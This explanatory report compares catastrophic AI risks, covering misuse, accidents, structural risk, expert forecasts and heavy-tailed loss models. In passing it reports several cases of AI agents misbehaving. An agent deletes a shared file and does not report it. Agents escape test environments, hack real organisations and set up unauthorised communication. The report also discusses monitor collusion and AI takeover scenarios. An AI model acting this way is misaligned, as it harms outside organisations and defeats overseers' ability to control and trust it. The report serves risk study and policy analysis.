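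Cheating here includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

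Real cases of cheating can be much worse. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. A ranking by frequency would count that attack the same as the deleted file.

The ranking is still useful where the differences are very large. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 78 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, so only a huge difference in severity could reverse their order. The rates for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon differ only by a factor of about two, which a modest difference in severity could offset. Rare and much more harmful behaviour may not appear in a test of this size. Estimating its frequency would require a method like the extreme value forecasts that Jones and colleagues made for Claude models.

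### Do minor incidents predict severe ones?

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that minor cheating is a warning of worse behaviour when more is at stake. Safety engineers have argued about a similar idea for almost a century. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers insurance company, estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many companies took these numbers to mean that preventing minor accidents would prevent major ones in the same proportion.

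Heinrich's triangle is an exceedance curve with three points: 330 accidents of any kind, 30 with an injury and one with a major injury. Reducing the total number of accidents reduces major injuries in proportion only if the curve keeps the same shape. Critics such as the safety consultant Fred Manuele object that nobody can check Heinrich's original records, and that severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones. BP's refinery in Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. Measures that prevent slips and falls do little to prevent refinery explosions. The curve for nuclear accidents changed shape after Three Mile Island, as moderate losses became less common while the tail became heavier.

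AI systems might fit the triangle better if one tendency causes both minor and serious misbehaviour. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research, published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. This is a reason to treat cheating as a warning, but it does not show how many serious incidents to expect for each minor one. Abraham and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that serious incidents may follow less severe ones and that responding early to fast-growing types of incident could reduce the risk of catastrophe.

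Wang tested a version of the idea by using each model's errors on the two easiest levels of questions to predict its severe errors (those scoring 3 or more) on the two hardest. The predicted ranking of the models matched the actual one only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.44 against a target of 0.75. The predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the true number of severe errors for four models and too low for the other 17.

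The slopes were similar on average for easy and hard questions, at 0.92 and 0.96. The main problem was that hard questions made errors more common at every level of severity, and results on the easy questions did not show by how much. A developer who wants to predict severe errors from minor ones would therefore need to collect the minor ones under equally difficult conditions.

The human raters also found that severe errors tended to be of a different kind from mild ones. Among the mildest errors, 71% were failures to recall a fact correctly and none were fabrications. Among those that scored 2 or more, 39% were fabrications and only 14% were failures of recall. A developer who eliminated every failure of recall would remove most of the mildest errors but leave 86% of the more severe ones.

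## Does misuse or accident dominate catastrophic AI risk?

Incident databases contain more malicious acts than system failures, but no global catastrophes. Judging which cause is more likely to produce one therefore depends on expert opinion and on arguments about how it could happen. The answer also depends on what counts as an accident, and some researchers think the most dangerous scenarios are neither accidents nor misuse.

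### Misuse, accident and structure

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes using an AI system. An accident, in the broadest sense, is harm that nobody intended, including harm from a system that pursues goals its developers did not want.

In a 2019 article for Lawfare, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed also examining how a technology changes the conditions in which people make decisions, which they called a structural perspective. For example, AI could make it harder to tell an aggressive country from a defensive one, or reward companies that sacrifice safety for performance. Either change could make a disaster more likely even if nobody misuses a system and none malfunctions.

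The 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian illustrates the difference. To avoid erratic behaviour, Uber disabled the car's automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving. An investigator who treats the crash as an accident would examine the software and the safety driver. One who takes the structural perspective would also examine whether competition to launch driverless taxis encouraged Uber to take the risk.

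Google DeepMind divides the risks of advanced AI into four areas, which *Risk Areas*, a summary of the company's safety report, describes as follows:

| Area | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | It gives human overseers convincing answers that it knows are wrong |
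| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | It overloads a power line that needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact, and no single one is at fault | People gradually lose control of political and economic decisions |

Accidents in the widest sense include misalignment and mistakes. Google DeepMind chose these areas because each calls for different precautions, so the division doesn't indicate how much harm each could do. The division also leaves out the case of a developer using its own system to seize power, which would not count as misuse because it would not go against the developer's intent.

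The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses similar categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

### The objections to "accident"

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger says he thinks the split between accident and misuse does more harm than good. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.) He objects that "accident" makes a catastrophe sound unpredictable, when the more likely cause is an obvious risk that people did not take seriously enough. He also thinks the word excuses developers, and that a side effect they knew about is not an accident.

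Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought that calling a risk "structural" is what excuses people, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that people who hear "accident" will only ask developers to be more careful, while competition keeps pushing developers to be less careful.

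Seb Farquhar, another participant, understood Krueger to mean that much of the risk, perhaps most, comes from negligent but unintended events. Farquhar placed these between accident and misuse. Rob Bensinger preferred to divide catastrophes only by whether the developers intended them. A would-be dictator losing control of an AI system would then count as an accident, because the dictator's wishes don't affect the outcome.

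Richard Ngo suggested dropping the distinction between misuse and accident in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI. As AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to pursue a goal by itself. The result may look the same as if the system had chosen the goal. Many of the defences also overlap, since a company can use similar tools to monitor its users and its AI systems.

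Ngo proposed the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AI systems that tries to gain power illegitimately, regardless of who is in charge. It could be as small as a terrorist cell or as large as an army. The category is sensible for planning monitoring, but it leaves out mistakes and races in which nobody is trying to gain power illegitimately. It also hides the fact that the threat of prison may deter a person but not an AI system.

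*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of giving it a single label. These include whether anyone intended the harm, whether it came from a human or an AI, and whether it followed a direct path or arose from feedback between many parts. This method preserves more information but does not produce a ranking.

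### How the sorting rule changes the answer

Suppose that expected harm from AI catastrophes came from five scenarios, in these invented proportions:

- deliberate attacks, 35%
- races in which every developer cuts corners, 25%
- developers who ignore known warnings, 20%
- a would-be dictator who loses control of an AI system, 10%
- flaws that nobody could have foreseen, 10%

The next table sorts them under four rules. All four follow Bensinger in counting the failed dictator as an accident.

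| Rule | Misuse | Accident | Other categories | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything unintended is an accident | 35% | 65% | none | Accident |
| Racing is structural | 35% | 40% | Structural 25% | Accident |
| Racing and ignored warnings are structural | 35% | 20% | Structural 45% | Structural |
| Racing is structural, and ignored warnings are negligence | 35% | 20% | Structural 25%, negligence 20% | Misuse |

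Misuse has the same share under every rule, but it is the smaller of two categories under one rule and the largest of four under another. Two researchers could therefore agree on the probability of every scenario and still disagree about which category dominates.

### The agents that left their test environments

Several incidents in 2026 were hard to classify as either misuse or accident. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks and dangerous in ways no human had directed.

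Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* agrees, calling it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the incident as a sign of loss of control. In an article from VUB, a university in Brussels, the mathematician Ann Dooms instead gives an explanation closer to negligence. She blames serious technical blunders and thinks that talk of malicious intentions protects them from scrutiny.

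These descriptions are compatible, because the agents did things their developers did not want and the developers had not contained them properly. Before this happened, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* had used a similar case, in which a model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes, as an example of an accident.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models' task was to break into a fictional target, and Anthropic had incorrectly told them they had no internet access. The company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but acknowledged that the line between the two is not sharp.

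A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also mentioned a British government test in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions online. The testers had deliberately given that model internet access, so a mistaken connection could not explain what happened. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, labels the original three cases a malfunction due to misconfiguration.

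Under Google DeepMind's definitions, whether an incident counts as a mistake or misalignment depends on what the system knew. A Claude model that believed it was attacking a simulation made a mistake. Another Claude model continued after recognising that its target was real. That looks more like misalignment, although in some runs the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. One of OpenAI's agents also noted that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised.

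Even the number of incidents is uncertain. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) adds a fourth, from January, which the original search missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so they are not independent failures.

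None of these incidents was close to a catastrophe, and they help little in estimating how often one would happen. They are better evidence that agents can cause unintended harm outside tests and that developers can take weeks or months to notice.

### What determines the tail of misuse?

The frequency of misuse depends on how many people can carry out an attack and how many of them want to. Suppose 1,000 people could make a particular weapon, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it. We would expect one attack every 1,000 years. If AI increased the number of capable people to 100,000 and nothing else changed, we would expect one every ten years.

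The severity of an attack depends on what the attacker wants and what the weapon can do. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible can look for the most vulnerable target, whereas an accident happens wherever the flaw is. But most attackers have limited aims, and even those who want mass casualties often fail. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed fewer than 20 people.

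Attackers who want chemical, biological or nuclear weapons need materials and equipment as well as information, a limit that Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, discusses in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory. Biological weapons may be the exception, because many people could get the materials and a lack of knowledge may be the main obstacle. The harm from a contagious pathogen also has a much heavier tail than the harm from a bomb, since the pathogen can keep spreading after the attacker has stopped.

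Defences affect both frequency and severity. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because it makes fixing and updating software cheaper, though attackers may adopt it sooner. He is less sure which side will benefit more in biology. He recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early and preparing vaccines quickly. He thinks restricting what models will answer can only delay misuse, because openly available models keep improving.

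Ngo points out that states, rather than terrorists, have probably built most of the worst biological weapons. The largest attacks may therefore come from a few actors who barely affect the number of attacks. If states are the main danger, keeping AI models secret may do little good, since a state will have its own models and wider access could help other countries defend themselves.

### What determines the tail of accidents?

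An accident can become large because many copies of a system have the same flaw, as with errors shared by different AI models. It can also become large because nobody stops it in time. Suppose the harm from a system starts at 1 and grows at a constant rate *g*, and people stop it at a constant rate *s*. The harm reaches *x* after ln(*x*)/*g* days, and the chance that nobody has stopped it by then is e^(−s ln(x)/g). The final harm *X* therefore follows

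P(X > x) = x^(−s/g)

This is a Pareto distribution with an alpha of *s*/*g*. If the harm grows at 10% a day, the tail depends on how quickly people can stop the system:

| Stopping rate per day | Alpha | Chance that the harm grows more than 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1 in 32 |

A system that resists correction lowers the stopping rate. Cutting that rate to a quarter makes a thousandfold increase about 30,000 times as likely, even though the number of accidents is the same. Real growth cannot continue forever, and people would probably try harder to stop a system as the damage became obvious. The formula also applies to pathogens, so accidents are not the only source of such a tail.

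The 2026 incidents provide some evidence about stopping rates. OpenAI's agents began communicating without permission in May, but the company did not connect them to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. Earlier that month, engineers had unknowingly erased the agents' message board, and the agents built another. The Anthropic incidents went unnoticed for up to several months, and the first two affected organisations the company reached had not detected them either. These delays show slow detection, which is different from a system that deliberately prevents people from shutting it down.

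Barak thinks current models have "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may misunderstand a task or cheat at it but generally do not pretend to do it while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If he is right, developers can use AI systems to monitor one another, and adding monitors helps as long as their errors are not too closely correlated. Monitors that colluded with the system they were watching could miss everything.

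The OpenAI incident partly supports him, because the agents were mostly trying to solve their assigned tasks. But agents with separate tasks also cooperated and adopted one another's goals, which weakens the assumption that monitors would remain independent.

Some accidents may be impossible to reverse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, because people can limit the total harm from a reversible failure even if they notice it late, but can only protect against an irreversible one beforehand.

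### Perrier's threshold model

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) tries to derive a heavy tail from a sudden change in a system's behaviour. The model has one control parameter, written here as *k*, which might represent computing power or the strength of an attack. The system stays in a safe state while *k* is below a critical value *c*, but jumps to a dangerous state and causes a loss *Y* when *k* rises above *c*. Since *k* varies at random, it has some chance of crossing the threshold.

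Perrier's theorem assumes that, for large losses,

P(Y > y) = P(k ≥ c + η(y))

where the offset η(*y*) shrinks to zero as *y* increases. Perrier concludes that limiting the chance of a huge loss is effectively the same as limiting the chance of crossing the threshold.

If the offset does shrink to zero, however, the formula does not give a Pareto tail. Suppose *k* has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold. The loss would then be, in effect, infinite in 1% of cases, so the chance of a loss above a billion would be close to 1%, and so would the chance of a loss above a trillion.

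Perrier's worked example has the opposite problem. The system's distance from the safe state is proportional to √(*k* − *c*). If the loss is proportional to this distance, a loss of *y* requires *k* to exceed the threshold *c* by an amount proportional to *y*². An exponential tail in *k* would then produce a thinner-than-exponential tail in *Y*, and a Pareto tail in *k* with an alpha of 1 would produce one in *Y* with an alpha of 2. The heavy tail comes entirely from the assumption about *k*, and crossing the threshold makes it lighter. The example has no sudden jump either, because the distance increases smoothly from zero.

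A version of the model can produce a Pareto tail if the dangerous state moves towards infinity as *k* falls towards the threshold *c*. But then a system just past the threshold would do far more harm than one well past it, which is hard to justify if *k* represents computing power.

The paper contains no data, and nobody has identified a real quantity that behaves like *k*. Looking for warning thresholds is still reasonable, but it can be hard to tell when a model has crossed one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

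### Leading at a thousand deaths and at a billion

The exceedance curves for misuse and accidents can cross. As an invented example, suppose misuse kills at least 1,000 people once in 20 years, with an alpha of 1, and accidents do so once in 200 years, with an alpha of 0.5.

| Deaths (at least) | Misuse, return period | Accident, return period | More frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 years | 200 years | Misuse, 10 times |
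| 100,000 | 2,000 years | 2,000 years | Equal |
| 1 million | 20,000 years | about 6,300 years | Accident, 3 times |
| 1 billion | 20 million years | 200,000 years | Accident, 100 times |

Whether misuse or accidents cause more expected harm depends on how many people a single event can kill. If no event can kill more than a million people, misuse causes about 395 expected deaths a year and accidents about 311. If the limit is the world's population of roughly 8 billion, misuse causes about 845 and accidents about 28,000. We could not determine which limit is right from records of events that killed a few thousand people.

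Accidents have the heavier tail in this example only by assumption. A researcher who expects attackers to obtain highly contagious pathogens and developers to correct faulty AI systems quickly could reasonably swap the two alphas.

### The case for putting misuse first

The biologist Kevin Esvelt makes a strong case for giving priority to misuse, though it concerns biotechnology generally and not only AI. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he warned that within a decade, tens of thousands of skilled people could have access to the information needed to start a pandemic on their own. Even if most of them would never do so, a single exception would be enough to cause a catastrophe, because the pathogen would spread by itself.

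AI could increase the number further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added safeguards to models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

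This case requires fewer assumptions about future AI because it relies on people who already exist and on documented motives. It is weakest at the step from information to a working weapon, where the physical limits Barak describes and the record of failed attacks suggest that many attempts would fail.

### The case for putting misalignment first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI system's developers don't choose its goals directly. Developers train the system until it behaves well, and it may acquire goals that happened to produce good behaviour in training. If such a system became much more capable than humans, it could disempower or kill them in pursuit of those goals, regardless of who built it or why.

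Bensinger's example of a failed dictator suggests another reason to put misalignment first. A person can misuse an extremely powerful system only if it does what that person wants. Until developers can reliably control such systems, attempts to use them for conquest could end in accidents. This argument is strongest for AI that can act against its user, and it does not apply to a model that merely gives a terrorist useful advice.

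Barak finds the book's scenario less realistic than *AI 2027*, in which successive AI systems help build their replacements and gradually become less trustworthy. He considers even that unlikely and expects to see warning signs first. But he thinks misalignment will either grow or shrink as AI takes over more AI research, and he is not certain which.

Anthropic argues in its risk report that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe and pervasive misalignment it has not noticed is very unlikely. Part of its case is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Models could gain those capabilities as they improve, and a lack of serious incidents with weaker models would then be weak evidence that the stronger ones are safe.

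If limited capability is the main protection, the risk could increase quickly as models improve, and a lack of serious incidents with weaker models would offer little reassurance about stronger ones. But the review was relatively lightweight, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

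### The case for putting structural risk first

Krueger thinks structural risk often better describes what could go wrong, and that people are more likely to find it plausible than a story about an AI system spontaneously turning against humans. For example, a developer may know that its system is unsafe but release it anyway because a competitor is about to release its own. Replacing one company's managers would not remove this competitive pressure.

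*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Krueger wrote with Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others, describes how people could gradually lose influence over governments and companies. People have some influence now because these institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, the institutions could stop serving human interests without any attack or sudden failure. An incident database would have no single event to record.

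Barak guesses that if the arrival of advanced AI goes badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of many factors. He compares it to the First World War, which no participant intended to become a four-year global conflict. In one of his scenarios, job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack leads the US government to restrict new models, and a secret race with China ends in a first strike. The scenario includes misuse and misaligned systems, but neither is enough to cause the disaster on its own.

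Structural risk looks large in such comparisons because almost every disaster has some structural cause. Suppose a race leads a company to skip a test, and the untested system causes a catastrophe. Ending the race would have prevented it, and so would fixing the system. If we attribute to each cause all the harm that removing it would prevent, the two shares add up to 200%. A large share for structural risk therefore doesn't imply a small share for accidents.

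### The case for putting concentration of power first

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a very small group seize a country. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that replace them might obey one leader, or have secret loyalties built in during development. The public would consider a secretly loyal system misaligned, even though it did exactly what the plotter intended. Anthropic's risk report covers deliberately engineered misalignment under a separate heading.

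Barak shares the concern about power but does not want to rely on AI systems to refuse illegitimate orders. These systems often lack the context to recognise a power grab, and he considers it undemocratic for companies to build systems that decide when to defy a government. He would rather give courts, legislators, journalists and the public strong AI systems to help them oversee those in power.

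Concentration of power can rank first or last depending on how harm is measured. If the measure is deaths, a bloodless coup that led to permanent dictatorship would count as zero, although many people would consider it worse than an attack that killed thousands.

Which risk dominates matters for policy because reducing one can increase another. Restricting powerful models to governments and a few trusted companies might reduce terrorism, but it would also give those organisations an advantage over everyone else. Better methods for controlling AI systems would help prevent accidents, but they might also make the systems more useful to a dictator.

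### What did 272 experts think?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to compare these risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds in late 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts who took part completed all three.

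The experts assessed 24 risks, each rating only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for the period to 2030. For 18 of the 24 risks, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% if companies and governments took no additional precautions. The five risks with the highest mean severity were:

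| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

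The table does not show whether misuse or accident dominates. Weapons and cyberattacks are misuse, but "dangerous capabilities" can cause harm through misuse, misalignment or other failures. The study put the chance of catastrophe from AI misalignment, a separate category, at about 17%, or 9% with practical precautions. Weapons and cyberattacks were rated slightly higher, but the dangerous capabilities category may include some of the misalignment risk. Competitive dynamics, a structural risk, could lead to misuse or accidents.

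The separate chances of catastrophe from each risk can't be combined into one overall chance. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because catastrophes are likely to be correlated and the study did not ask about their combined probability.

### Problems with the severity scale

The definition of "catastrophic" combines very different harms. MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the scale, puts more than a million deaths, financial losses of at least $100 billion and a global loss of privacy all at level 5. Experts were told to use the highest level that applied, so a $100 billion loss in which nobody died would count as catastrophic.

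These thresholds are far apart. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety measures. At that rate, a million deaths would equal $13 trillion, or 130 times the financial threshold of $100 billion. A repeat of Hurricane Andrew could come close to the financial threshold in insured losses alone.

News coverage can obscure this distinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", although it later gives the full definition. The study does not show how much of the 21.5% comes from scenarios with more than a million deaths.

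Averaging the scale's levels causes another problem, because they only rank severity, like the ratings in the MIT incident tracker. Level 3 includes disasters that kill up to 99 people, level 4 those that kill up to a million, and level 5 anything worse. Suppose one risk is certain to produce a level 3 disaster that kills 50 people. Another has a 50% chance of negligible harm (level 1) and a 50% chance of killing just over a million people (level 5). Both have a mean severity of 3, but the second has about 10,000 times as many expected deaths.

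The real results show the same compression. Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities both had a mean of 3.49, although the chance of catastrophe was nearly five percentage points lower for competitive dynamics. The mean for false information was only 0.05 lower than for dangerous capabilities, but its chance of catastrophe was about 40% lower. The chance of level 5 is therefore a better measure than the mean for comparing catastrophic risks. But like the mean, it counts an event that kills a million people the same as human extinction, because both are level 5.

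Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may not be equivalent across types of harm, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also note that their participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, which is the most important figure for comparing tails.

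### Do other forecasts separate the causes?

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, but for much larger disasters. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe that kills 800 million people by 2030. These estimates do not necessarily contradict the Delphi study. If a disaster with a million deaths had a 21.5% chance, a Pareto tail with an alpha of about 0.6 would give roughly 0.35% for 800 million. This calculation assumes that all of the 21.5% comes from deaths, which sets the chance of a million deaths as high as the Delphi figure allows.

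Most such forecasts treat AI as a single cause. One exception is a 2021 survey by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett, who asked 75 researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how it had probably happened. The options included war, other misuse, and a superintelligent system with the wrong goals. The researchers disagreed considerably about which was most likely and were not very confident in their own answers.

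In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century and a one-in-thirty chance from engineered pandemics. Engineered pandemics can be accidental and need not involve AI, so these figures only roughly compare misalignment with misuse. Ord ranked misalignment first for the most extreme outcomes, while the Delphi experts put weapons and cyberattacks slightly ahead for disasters that could be as small as a $100 billion loss. The rankings would differ in this way if the risk curves crossed, but they could also differ because the estimates came from different people and covered different periods.

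## How much weight should the extreme tail get?

Counting incidents gives the extreme tail too little weight, but an analyst can also give it too much. Most of a risk's expected harm may come from events that have never happened, in which case the ranking depends on a guess about those events.

### Where does the tail stop?

With no upper limit on severity, source B's expected harm is 1,100 a year and source A's is 1,000. If no incident can do more harm than some limit *M*, B's mean severity falls from 11 to 11 − 10 × M^(−0.1). The limits below don't affect A, because its incidents are far too small to reach them.

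| Largest possible incident | How often B reaches it | B's expected harm per year | Worse source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | once in 20 years | 599 | A |
| 1 million | once in 40,000 years | 849 | A |
| 8 billion | once in 780 million years | 998 | A, by 0.2% |
| No limit | | 1,100 | B |

B is worse only if a single incident can do more than 10 billion units of harm. That is more than the number of people alive if the unit is deaths, and more than the world's total wealth if the unit is millions of dollars, since it comes to $10 quadrillion. The difference between 849 and 998 comes entirely from incidents that B would produce less than once in 40,000 years, and no record is long enough to show whether B can produce them.

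A limit reduces the effect of errors in alpha. With ten years of data and no limit, B's expected harm could be anywhere between 700 and 3,200 a year. A limit of 8 billion narrows the range to about 680 to 1,720, because it lowers the estimate most when the tail is heaviest.

### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that uncertainty about the spread of a thin-tailed distribution can create a heavy tail. He called his main result the dismal theorem.

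Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution with a known mean, and an analyst estimates its spread from ten observations. The true spread could be larger than the estimate, so the analyst has to average over its possible values. The result is a Student's t distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has a power-law tail. The chance of a value at least five estimated standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 3,700, compared with 1 in 3.5 million if the analyst knew the spread. More observations make the tail thinner, but it remains a power law for any finite number of them.

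Weitzman applied this to future consumption, the goods and services people will have to live on. He set today's consumption at 1 and wrote future consumption as *C* = e^*Y*, where *Y* is uncertain. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less, and Weitzman assumed that its value is C^(−η), with η (eta) around 2. Someone whose consumption halved would then value an extra unit four times as much. The expected value of an extra unit in the future is proportional to the average of

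e^(−ηY)

If *Y* is normal with known mean μ and spread *s*, the average of e^(−ηY) is e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite. If *s* is unknown, the average is infinite, because the chance of a very negative *Y* falls only as a power of its size while e^(−ηY) grows exponentially. The expected loss from a catastrophe that could reduce consumption without limit is also infinite when η is above 1.

Evidence about a tail may be scarce, as it is for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) fitted two distributions to the same two probabilities, a 50% chance of at least 3°C of warming and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C.

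| Warming of at least | Pareto | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 1 in 3.3 billion |

The two agree about moderate warming but differ by a factor of 20,000 at 10°C. Later research has reduced the uncertainty somewhat. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) narrowed its likely range from 2–4.5°C in 2007 to 2.5–4°C in 2021, so a 15% chance of 4.5°C now looks too high.

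The harm from such warming was just as uncertain. A widely used formula, from a model by the economist William Nordhaus, put the loss from 10°C of warming at only 19% of world output. If the economy grew by 2% a year for two centuries, output would reach 44 times today's level, instead of 55 times without the warming. Weitzman found this unconvincing, and Nordhaus had not intended the formula for such high temperatures.

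### Nordhaus's reply and Weitzman's response

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus agreed that the choice of distribution matters but concluded that the theorem's conditions do not hold for many uncertain risks. He developed his objections in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

Weitzman's assumptions imply that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention would be ruinously expensive, so Nordhaus thought it more realistic to treat such a loss as extremely but not infinitely bad.

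Nordhaus also thought that evidence could limit the tail. He used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core records to derive an upper limit on climate sensitivity of about 12°C. To see how far consumption might fall, he studied declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail index was 4.2 for declines of at least 15% and 2.4 for those above 70%.

If consumption itself has a power-law tail, the expected value of an extra unit is infinite only when η is at least as large as the tail index. (Nordhaus put the threshold one higher because he used the tail index in a formula that requires the exponent of the density.) With η at 2, both estimates give a finite expected value. But the estimate for the worst declines has a margin of error of 0.75 and partly reflects the collapse of a single country, Liberia. A country in crisis can also get help from abroad, which would be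 impossible if the whole world were in crisis.

Nordhaus suggested checking whether a decision stops changing as the analyst includes rarer events. For example, a city might forbid building within 100 metres of a fault to guard against the 100-year earthquake. If planning for the 1,000-year and 10,000-year earthquakes barely changes that distance, the tail does not dominate the decision. If the distance keeps growing, there is no best policy. B's expected harm does level off, but so slowly that B's ranking against A changes only when the analyst includes incidents larger than 10 billion.

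In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) answered the original objections by arguing that the infinity was not the main problem. Anyone can remove it by putting a limit on the loss, but the answer then depends heavily on that limit. In an example from his original article, a society that values its survival at 1,000 times its yearly consumption should give up 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. At 100 times, which is roughly what studies find for one person's life, the same formula gives 33%.

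Weitzman wanted economists to try many assumptions about the tail and tell policymakers how much the results depended on them. He did not conclude that society should spend nearly everything on preventing climate change. Nordhaus (2011) accepted in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that there is no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis.

Nordhaus was right that a limit makes the expected loss finite, but someone still has to justify where to set it. Knowledge from outside the record of disasters can help. Weitzman considered genetically modified crops less dangerous than climate change, partly because countless combinations of genes have already arisen and undergone natural selection. He also thought a large asteroid impact was thousands of times less likely than a climate cataclysm, since astronomers know much about orbits and past collisions.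 He listed runaway computer systems among other possible catastrophes but did not estimate their probability.

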